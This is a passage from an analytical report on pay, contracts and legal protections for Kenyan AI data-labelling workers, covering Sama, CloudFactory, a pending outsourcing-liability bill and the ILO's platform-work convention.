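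Sama's estimate was also low compared with others. The Lake Naivasha estimate for 2025 is 40,655 shillings before deductions, and WageIndicator's 2024 demonstration started from 51,868. The places, years and methods differ, and prices rose in the meantime. Still, a company can advertise a living wage based on one estimate while paying little more than half of another.

Managers told the researchers that most employees had yearly contracts that Sama renewed. But most of the workers the researchers spoke to had contracts of one or three months, and some had contracts of only a week. One worker, interviewed on a Friday, did not know whether there would be a contract the following week. People who missed their targets sometimes stayed an extra hour without pay or came in for five or six unpaid hours on a Saturday, partly because they were afraid of ending up on the bench.

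Several workers said that male managers offered women jobs in return for sex, and that some women saw a relationship with a manager as the only way to keep their jobs. One worker called such exploitation "so common it doesn't even make news anymore". Others said that Sama put pregnant women on the bench shortly before they were due, to avoid paying for three months of maternity leave. One worker said this had happened to five to seven friends.

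The researchers heard about sexual exploitation at more than one office, which makes it unlikely that a single manager was responsible. But 46 interviews cannot show what share of women experienced it. An anonymous survey of all female staff could have given a better estimate.

Some of the same research is favorable to Sama. Managers said its wages were 10–15% higher than at similar firms, and employees who had worked at other firms thought it was one of the better employers. Some employees had paid off debts, bought small assets or gone back to school, while others were borrowing at high interest to get to the end of the month.

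### Better off and still badly paid

Muldoon and colleagues cite the experiment and do not dispute its results. They judge Sama differently from Atkin and colleagues because they compared its jobs with a standard of decent work, which includes a living wage, reasonable security and freedom from harassment. Atkin and colleagues compared people who had a chance of working at Sama with similar people who did not.

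A job can greatly improve someone's income and still pay too little to support a family. For example, the average person in the comparison group earned 13,440 shillings a month. The labeller who showed the researchers a payslip earned 23,805, or about 10,400 more, though the real gain was smaller because prices rose between the two studies. The labeller's pay was still about 3,700 shillings less than Sama's own living wage.

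The findings on well-being are also compatible. The referral group was more satisfied on average, but an average can rise even if managers mistreat some women very badly. The studies also took place at different times, and Sama may have become a worse employer after 2020. Its pay looked less generous. Atkin and colleagues put average pay at $301 a month including benefits, while in 2023 Kenyan workers reported base wages of $146 to $205. Part of this gap comes from the benefits and the weaker shilling.

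Workers with few alternatives may gain from a bad job, so the experiment cannot show that Sama's wages were fair. Nor can the interviews show that workers would have been better off if Sama had never come to Kenya.

### The argument over impact sourcing

Janah, Sama's founder, argued that work would help poor people more than expensive aid programmes. The experiment supports an important part of this case for impact sourcing. Applicants benefited when they had a good chance of a job, but the course alone brought no clear benefit.

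Sama went further, advertising that people's earnings rose 3.6 times on average when they joined. In the experiment, the comparison group's average earnings also rose 3.6 times, from 3,686 shillings a month at the start to 13,440 at the end, though almost none of its members had worked at Sama. Many had been unemployed when they applied and later found other work. Sama may have measured its figure over a different period, but comparing earnings before and after hiring credits the company with improvements that would have happened anyway.

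The same problem affects Sama's count of the people it had helped. By early 2023 it claimed to have reached more than 65,000 people, including 41,157 dependants of its workers. At the Nairobi office, 70% of the recruits it counted as disadvantaged had lived on less than $1.90 a day. These recruits probably had the most to gain. But managers in Gulu told Muldoon and colleagues that they preferred graduates, who learned the work faster. A firm that hires people who could have found another office job does less to reduce poverty, even if its clients get better data.

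Muldoon and colleagues blame competition for much of this. A client can move its work to a cheaper supplier, so a firm that offers higher wages or longer contracts risks losing business. Sama had also stopped being a non-profit and had raised $70 million in one round from investors who would expect a return, though its managers said two of them, a development fund and a pension fund, were willing to accept lower profits.

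Sama also benefited from having far more applicants than jobs. Its managers said that at any time about 40,000 people had applied, 2,000 had finished the course and 1,000 former workers were waiting for new projects. This let Sama staff a new project quickly and made its workers afraid to complain. The experiment suggests that it may also have harmed some of the 2,000, if they turned down other work while they waited for Sama.

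It is hard to know how much more Sama could have afforded to pay. After the researchers presented their findings, Sama raised base wages to its living-wage benchmark, extended the standard contract to 12 months and stopped using screen-monitoring software. It also began a campaign against sexual harassment and introduced systems to prevent unpaid overtime. It made these changes between August and November 2023, and some of the workers confirmed them in follow-up conversations. Sama's Fairwork score rose from zero to five out of ten.

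Sama therefore had some room to improve, and it kept working for Meta for more than two years afterwards. Even after the changes, workers could still go unpaid between contracts in 2025. Sama went into liquidation a year later, but no published accounts show that wages had anything to do with it.

Muldoon and colleagues want clients to require better conditions and governments to hold clients responsible for their suppliers. Some of the better conditions at Sama already existed because clients had asked for them. These measures would also reduce the disadvantage for a supplier that treats its workers well, if its competitors had to meet the same requirements.

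### What nobody has measured

None of these studies gives a reliable average wage for Kenyan data workers, because researchers have no complete list of them from which to draw a random sample. Platforms could fill part of this gap with their payment records, which would show earnings per task but not always how long people waited for each task.

People who work entirely from home are largely missing from this research. Only three of the 67 moderators who answered a question about where they worked were fully remote, and the research at Sama concerned office jobs. The DLA's survey included platform workers, but separate figures for them would be much more useful to the association because their pay can fall without any change in a contract.

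The effect of the work on mental health is also unknown. The surveys recorded exhaustion and stress, and the experiment measured life satisfaction, but none of these studies compared data workers' diagnoses with those of similar people in other jobs. The medical evidence on the Facebook moderators also lacks this comparison.

No one has measured whether organizing raises pay, either. The DLA could repeat its survey each year and ask workers which company they work for, whether they belong to the association and how long their contracts are. If contracts became longer at companies that had negotiated with the DLA and stayed the same elsewhere, the association would have much better evidence of its influence than it has now.

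The experiment ended while Sama was still hiring. If the economists can still reach the participants, another round of phone calls would show whether those hired by Sama kept any of their advantage after it began to close.

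## Contracts, a code of conduct and the law on who is responsible

The DLA's best claim to have changed how people are hired is at CloudFactory, where the association's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, once worked.

### Two groups of workers at CloudFactory

Kanyugi finished an economics degree in 2016 but could not find a job in finance. He was selling clothes on the street when a friend told him that CloudFactory was hiring. Applicants needed no qualifications but had to pass a test of analytical thinking and computer skills. He told Arets that he worked in four-hour shifts, with simple tasks in the morning and a harder project in the afternoon. He labelled images and maps.

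He earned around 20,000 shillings a month, or about 180 dollars, which was just too little to be taxed. He spent about 80 dollars of that on travel. If he worked eight hours a day for 22 days a month, he earned about a dollar an hour, or 57 cents after travel.

CloudFactory gave its regular employees insurance, a pension, bonuses and maternity leave, but paid its freelancers only for the hours they worked. Freelancers who fell ill or took leave had no guarantee of a place when they returned. If only the firm's 130 staff had these benefits in 2025, its 3,000 freelancers, about 96% of its workers, had none of them.

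A company whose clients buy work one project at a time cannot easily promise 3,000 people permanent jobs, but it could pay them for a few sick days while a project lasts.

### The model contract and the code

The association has helped write a model contract, which is a template for agreements between employers and workers, and a code of conduct, which sets standards that employers promise to follow. MEA-INDL's *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up* (2025), a conference page announcing a talk by the DLA's president, Joan Kinyua, describes these as the first of their kind for AI data workers in Kenya and credits her with a large part in developing them.

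In October 2025 AFP reported that the association wanted the contract to guarantee "equitable pay", freedom of association, breaks, and psychological support for people exposed to harmful content. Kanyugi had earlier also mentioned sick leave and maternity leave. He said the labour ministry, the IT ministry and a human rights organization were among those helping to draft the code. No company appears to have announced signing up to the code or adopting the contract.

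These descriptions do not specify a wage. "Equitable pay" could mean the legal minimum, which most respondents to the DLA's survey already earned, or the Living Tariff, which very few did. A company could promise equitable pay without paying anyone more. Kanyugi calls the idea of a minimum Living Tariff "ingenious". Writing it into the contract would give workers a figure they could enforce.

The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Computer Weekly that companies exploit a gap in Kenyan contracts because "they know the law is not there". His claim is truer for freelancers than for employees. The Employment Act gives employees three months' paid maternity leave, and paid sick leave after two months' service. The model contract would add little to those rights if their company obeys the law. A freelancer has these rights only if a contract grants them or a court decides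 that the freelancer is really an employee.

The contract would also be easier to enforce than the code. A worker whose signed contract includes sick pay can sue if the company refuses to pay it. If a company breaks a voluntary code, the association can complain to the ministries or the press, but it probably cannot take the company to court. Companies therefore have more reason to resist the contract.

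Clients could strengthen both documents by buying only from firms that adopt them. Some clients already set their own rules. OpenAI told AFP that it has strict requirements for subcontractors on safety, fair pay, discrimination and workers' rights, and acts when a subcontractor breaches them. But labellers who do not know they are working for OpenAI have no reason to look for its rules. The code could require firms to show workers any standards the client has imposed, with the client's name removed if necessary.

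### Did the association lengthen the contracts?

By June 2026 CloudFactory was offering three- and six-month contracts on new projects, according to WageIndicator. When Kinyua worked there, she had signed a new contract every month. Longer contracts need renewing less often, which gives managers fewer chances to get rid of a worker who complains.

A three-month contract is also long enough for an employee to qualify for paid sick leave. But WageIndicator does not say whether the workers on the new contracts are employees. If they are still freelancers paid only for hours worked, a six-month contract could leave them without income whenever the client sends no work, so they would also need guaranteed hours.

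WageIndicator links the change to the association's publicity, but CloudFactory does not appear to have explained it. The order of events gives some support to the idea that the association played a part, because Kanyugi had said about a year before the change that the firm was willing to offer longer contracts. He is unlikely to have known this without contact between the two sides, either directly or through the ministries.

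However, the longer contracts apply to new projects, so they may only reflect longer orders from clients. CloudFactory would risk little by hiring people for six months if it had already sold six months of work. Comparing the workers' contracts with the clients' orders would test this explanation. It would also help to know whether Nairobi firms that had never dealt with the association lengthened their contracts at the same time.

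The evidence that outside pressure changed the company is stronger for Sama than for CloudFactory. Some Sama workers confirmed the improvements that followed the study by Muldoon and colleagues, but nobody has published a similar check on CloudFactory.

Kanyugi had also said that CloudFactory was willing to raise pay and cover travel, but WageIndicator reports only the longer contracts. Longer contracts probably cost the company the least of the three. If CloudFactory had paid Kanyugi's fares, he would have kept $180 a month instead of $100. Covering similar fares for a thousand commuters would cost $80,000 a month.

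### Two bills with the same name

A code binds only the companies that accept it, so the association also wants better laws. In February 2026 Kinyua told the AI Now Institute that parliament had recently made matters worse by passing the Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024. She said workers could now sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company that hired it.

She was wrong about the law, but the mistake is understandable because Kenya's parliament received two different bills called the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024 within days of each other. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader of the National Assembly, sponsored one, and Aaron Cheruiyot, the majority leader of the Senate, sponsored the other.

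| | National Assembly Bill No. 49 | Senate Bill No. 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the bill | 1 November 2024 | 11 November 2024 |
| Main subjects | Banking, credit, microfinance and product standards | Foreign investment, employment, housing, land and counterfeit goods |
| Outsourcing clause | No | Yes |
| Progress | In force since 27 December 2024 | Third reading in the Senate on 7 August 2025, then sent to the National Assembly |

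The president signed the first bill on 11 December 2024, according to Kenya Law's *Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024). A summary by the accounting firm EY, *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025), lists six laws that the act amended, and the Employment Act is not among them. The clause that worries Kinyua is in the second bill. A page on the parliamentary monitoring website Mzalendo, *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), lists the Senate's third reading as that bill's latest stage and shows no presidential assent.

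Kinyua probably confused the pending bill with the Act that did pass, since she gave the Act's title. Or she may have meant that the Senate had passed its bill six months before. Journalists have also confused the bill with the Act. Kipruto (2026), in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, describes the pending bill as mainly about banking and microfinance, which are the subjects of the Act.

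Kipruto reported on 8 July 2026 that the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly and that debate would resume after 28 July, when members returned from recess. If the Assembly approves the bill, the president must still sign it. Until then, workers can sue foreign clients under the existing law, as the Facebook moderators are doing.

Opponents had earlier asked the High Court to stop the bill. The Oversight Lab and 35 other petitioners, including digital workers and civil society groups, said that the Senate had ignored their written submissions and that its trade committee had not produced a report on public participation. In June 2026 Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition as "premature, speculative, and legally unsustainable" (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). He said that the National Assembly could still change or reject the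 bill, and that the petitioners could present their views there. They can also return to court if parliament violates their rights. He did not decide whether the outsourcing clause is constitutional.

### What the clause would change

Clause 11 of Parliament of Kenya's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), in the version published for the Senate, would add section 5A to the Employment Act. This section would make an outsourcing company "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" that relates to the contract of employment. The company could not defend itself by arguing that somebody else had benefited from the employee's work.

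Wanjiku (2025), in *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law*, writes that the bill would give companies such as Meta and Google immunity. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes the same proposal as a way to make outsourcing firms accountable to their workers. TechCabal's headline is closer to the wording of the clause, which makes the outsourcing firm responsible without making it the only responsible party. The clause does not bar workers from suing the client.

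The client's lawyers could still use the new section in court, arguing that parliament named the outsourcing firm because it meant to leave the client out. They could also rely on clause 10, which defines outsourcing as the transfer of an organization's activities and "decision rights" to another company. A client that has given up its decision rights can more easily deny that it controlled the workers.

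Section 5A would also require the outsourcing firm to make sure workers have the tools they need, even when someone else owns them. This could weaken an argument that has helped the moderators. In 2023 a judge provisionally called Meta their "true employer", partly because they worked on Facebook's software. Under the new section, Meta could reply that using a client's software is an ordinary part of outsourcing.

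Workers could answer that a client that sets the targets and measures each person's output has kept some decision rights, whatever its contract with the supplier says. The bill's definition of an employer is also close to the present one, so they could still argue that the outsourcing firm was acting as the client's agent when it hired them. And a claim over human trafficking or a violation of constitutional rights may not count as a claim about an employment contract. The clause would probably make it harder to sue a client, but judges would have to decide how much.

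Other parts of the bill could help workers. Clause 10 would extend the definition of "employee" to people who do outsourced work remotely. Clause 12 would count a remote location as a workplace under the safety law. If a home worker spends 5,000 shillings a month on a laptop, internet and electricity, the employer's duty to provide tools could relieve the worker of much of that cost.

These protections are less certain to reach people on task platforms. The bill still defines an employer as someone who has entered into a "contract of service", and a platform will say it has no such contract with the self-employed people on its website. Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement and has worked for Uber for 11 years, wants parliament to state in clause 10 that workers hired online are employees.

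### One claim for unpaid wages

Suppose a labeller earns 25,000 shillings a month at a Nairobi outsourcing firm that works for a foreign carmaker. The carmaker cancels the project, and the firm fails to pay the 50,000 shillings it owes her for her last two months of work.

Under the present law she can sue the firm for breaking her contract. She can also sue the carmaker, but she first needs the court's permission to deliver the papers abroad, and must then show that the carmaker was also her employer or was liable for some other reason. The moderators have spent years on these questions, so she would be unwise to sue the carmaker on her own for 50,000 shillings and would need to sue with her colleagues.

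If the clause were in force, her case against the firm would be slightly easier, because the firm could not argue that the carmaker was responsible for having benefited from her work. The carmaker would ask the judge to remove it from the case because section 5A makes the firm responsible. The table shows what she would recover, before legal costs, if the judge kept the carmaker in the case or removed it. It assumes that a failing firm could pay her only 10,000 shillings.

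| Amount recovered, in shillings | Without the clause | With the clause, carmaker stays in the case | With the clause, carmaker leaves the case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The firm can pay in full | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| The firm is failing and the carmaker is found liable if tried | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| The firm is failing and the carmaker is not found liable | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

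The worker loses money through the clause only if the outsourcing firm cannot pay, the carmaker would otherwise have been liable, and the judge reads the clause as protecting the carmaker. Sama's liquidation shows that a large outsourcing firm can fail. A firm could prepare for this by requiring its client to reimburse it for workers' claims, but a firm that depends on one big client may not be able to insist on this.

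If a labeller works from home for a foreign platform, there may be no outsourcing firm in Nairobi to sue. Section 5A could then make the platform responsible if a court accepted it as her employer, but she would still have to collect the money from a company abroad.

### Investment and accountability

Cheruiyot says businesses asked for these legal changes "to make us more attractive for investment", according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Senator clarifies his proposed bill*. He says the trade ministry proposed the outsourcing clause on behalf of companies in the industry. The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights* reports his assurance that Kenyan labour law would still apply to disputes.

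In the National Assembly, Ichung'wah has focused on remote workers. Capital FM reports that he told members the Employment Act was written for people with an appointment letter and a physical place of work. He argued that companies struggle to hire remote workers under the old rules, and that changing them would create jobs.

The investment argument is plausible, because a company choosing between Kenya and Uganda will consider the risk of being sued, and President Ruto told Sama that the bill would end its troubles in court. But in their reported remarks, neither Cheruiyot nor Ichung'wah estimated how many jobs the clause would bring. Companies also choose a country for its wages, language skills and internet connections, which the clause would not affect.

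Outsourcing firms might not gain much either. The trade union federation COTU warned that the bill favours multinationals over both workers and local outsourcing firms, according to Mbaitu FM's *COTU Warns Business Laws Bill 2024 Threatens Workers’ Rights in Tech Sector*. If a court read the clause as protecting clients, a Kenyan firm could have to pay all the compensation for illnesses that moderators developed from videos its client had sent. This is a serious objection because the bill's sponsors want to promote these firms.

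The petitioners objected on different grounds, arguing that it is unjust to leave the local firm solely liable when the foreign companies benefit from the work and control the tools, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. They have reason to be suspicious of the timing, because Cheruiyot's bill came out less than two months after the Court of Appeal allowed the moderators' cases against Meta to continue.

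Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, says a victory for them could establish that technology companies are liable for wrongdoing at their subcontractors, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*. The clause could keep later workers from relying on such a judgment. It would probably not end the present cases, because courts normally assume that a new law does not apply to past events unless parliament clearly states that it does.

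Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, objects to the bill's treatment of outsourced workers but otherwise calls it "a good bill". Parliament could meet much of her objection by adding a sentence to section 5A stating that it does not limit a worker's right to sue the client. Workers would keep the new protections and would always have a local company to sue. The government has little reason to refuse this change if it only wants to modernize the law for remote work, but it would have one if it wants to assure foreign clients that nobody will sue them in Kenya.

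### A union ruling and a bill on AI

Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a June 2026 court decision allows outsourced workers to join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace. An agency cleaner at a unionized factory could gain a lot from this. But most labellers have a client abroad and no unionized colleagues in the same building, so they have no agreement to share. To get one at an outsourcing firm, they would still need a union with a majority.

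Kenya also has a proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill. In *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, Monyango argues that institutions that use AI to decide on hiring, loans and insurance must remain accountable for the results. Labellers would benefit from the same principle if it applied to software that scores their work or closes their accounts, but a rule about how companies use AI would not by itself raise their pay.

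### What the platform workers asked for in Geneva

Governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. At its annual conference in June 2026, they were due to agree on the first convention for people who work through digital platforms.

At their Nairobi press briefing, the DLA and its allies asked for recognition as workers and for platforms to prevent harm to physical and mental health, according to The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026). Alutalala asked governments to require social protection and mental health support. Jemimah Nyakongo of HomeNet International, which represents home-based workers, wanted the convention to include formally self-employed people who depend on a platform for their income.

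Her demand matters to labellers because a convention that covered only employees would have excluded Remotasks' Kenyan workers, whom the company counted as self-employed.

The conference adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June. It deals with pay, health and safety, social security, algorithmic management and the correct classification of workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026), a summary by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for working conditions, says the convention covers self-employed people as well as employees. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) lists data work and online freelancing among the kinds of work the convention covers, along with ride-hailing and delivery.

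A person who labels images at home through a task platform is therefore within its scope. It is less clear whether office workers are covered. Someone at CloudFactory may receive every task through software, but an outsourcing firm that hires people to work in its own office is not obviously a digital labour platform. Kenya could remove the doubt by giving both groups the same protection in its own law.

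### What Kenya has to do

The vote in Geneva did not bind Kenya. Governments must now decide whether to ratify the convention and put it into national law, as Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) explains. The process has several steps:

1. Under the ILO's constitution, the government must submit the convention to parliament or another competent authority within a year, or within 18 months in exceptional cases. For Kenya, the normal deadline is June 2027.
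2. Kenyan law requires the Cabinet and then the National Assembly to approve ratification. The Assembly must give the public a chance to comment.
3. The government registers the ratification with the ILO. A convention normally takes effect a year after two countries have registered, and a country that ratifies later has a year from its own registration.
4. Kenya brings its laws and labour inspections into line with the convention.

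Kenya must submit the convention even if it does not want to ratify it. If the usual timetable applies, it could not bind any country before mid-2027.

Under Article 2 of Kenya's constitution, a treaty Kenya has ratified becomes part of Kenyan law. If Kenya ratified the convention, a labeller could cite it in court. Her case would be much stronger if parliament had also passed detailed rules, because conventions often let each country decide how to meet a general duty.

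Suppose a platform closes a worker's account the day before it is due to pay her. A Kenyan law could require the platform to give a reason, have a person review the decision and pay for the work it had already accepted. If the platform refused, she could go to a labour officer. Without such a law, she might have to persuade a judge to derive these duties from the convention.

The ILO would not recover her wages either. It examines governments' reports and publishes criticism. A workers' organization such as COTU can also complain to the ILO that a country is violating a convention it has ratified. This can embarrass a government, but the ILO cannot fine a platform.

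Kenya would also have to enforce its rules against companies with no office in the country. To avoid new obligations, a platform could leave at short notice, as Remotasks did. It would gain less by moving the work to India or the Philippines if those countries had also ratified and enforced the convention.
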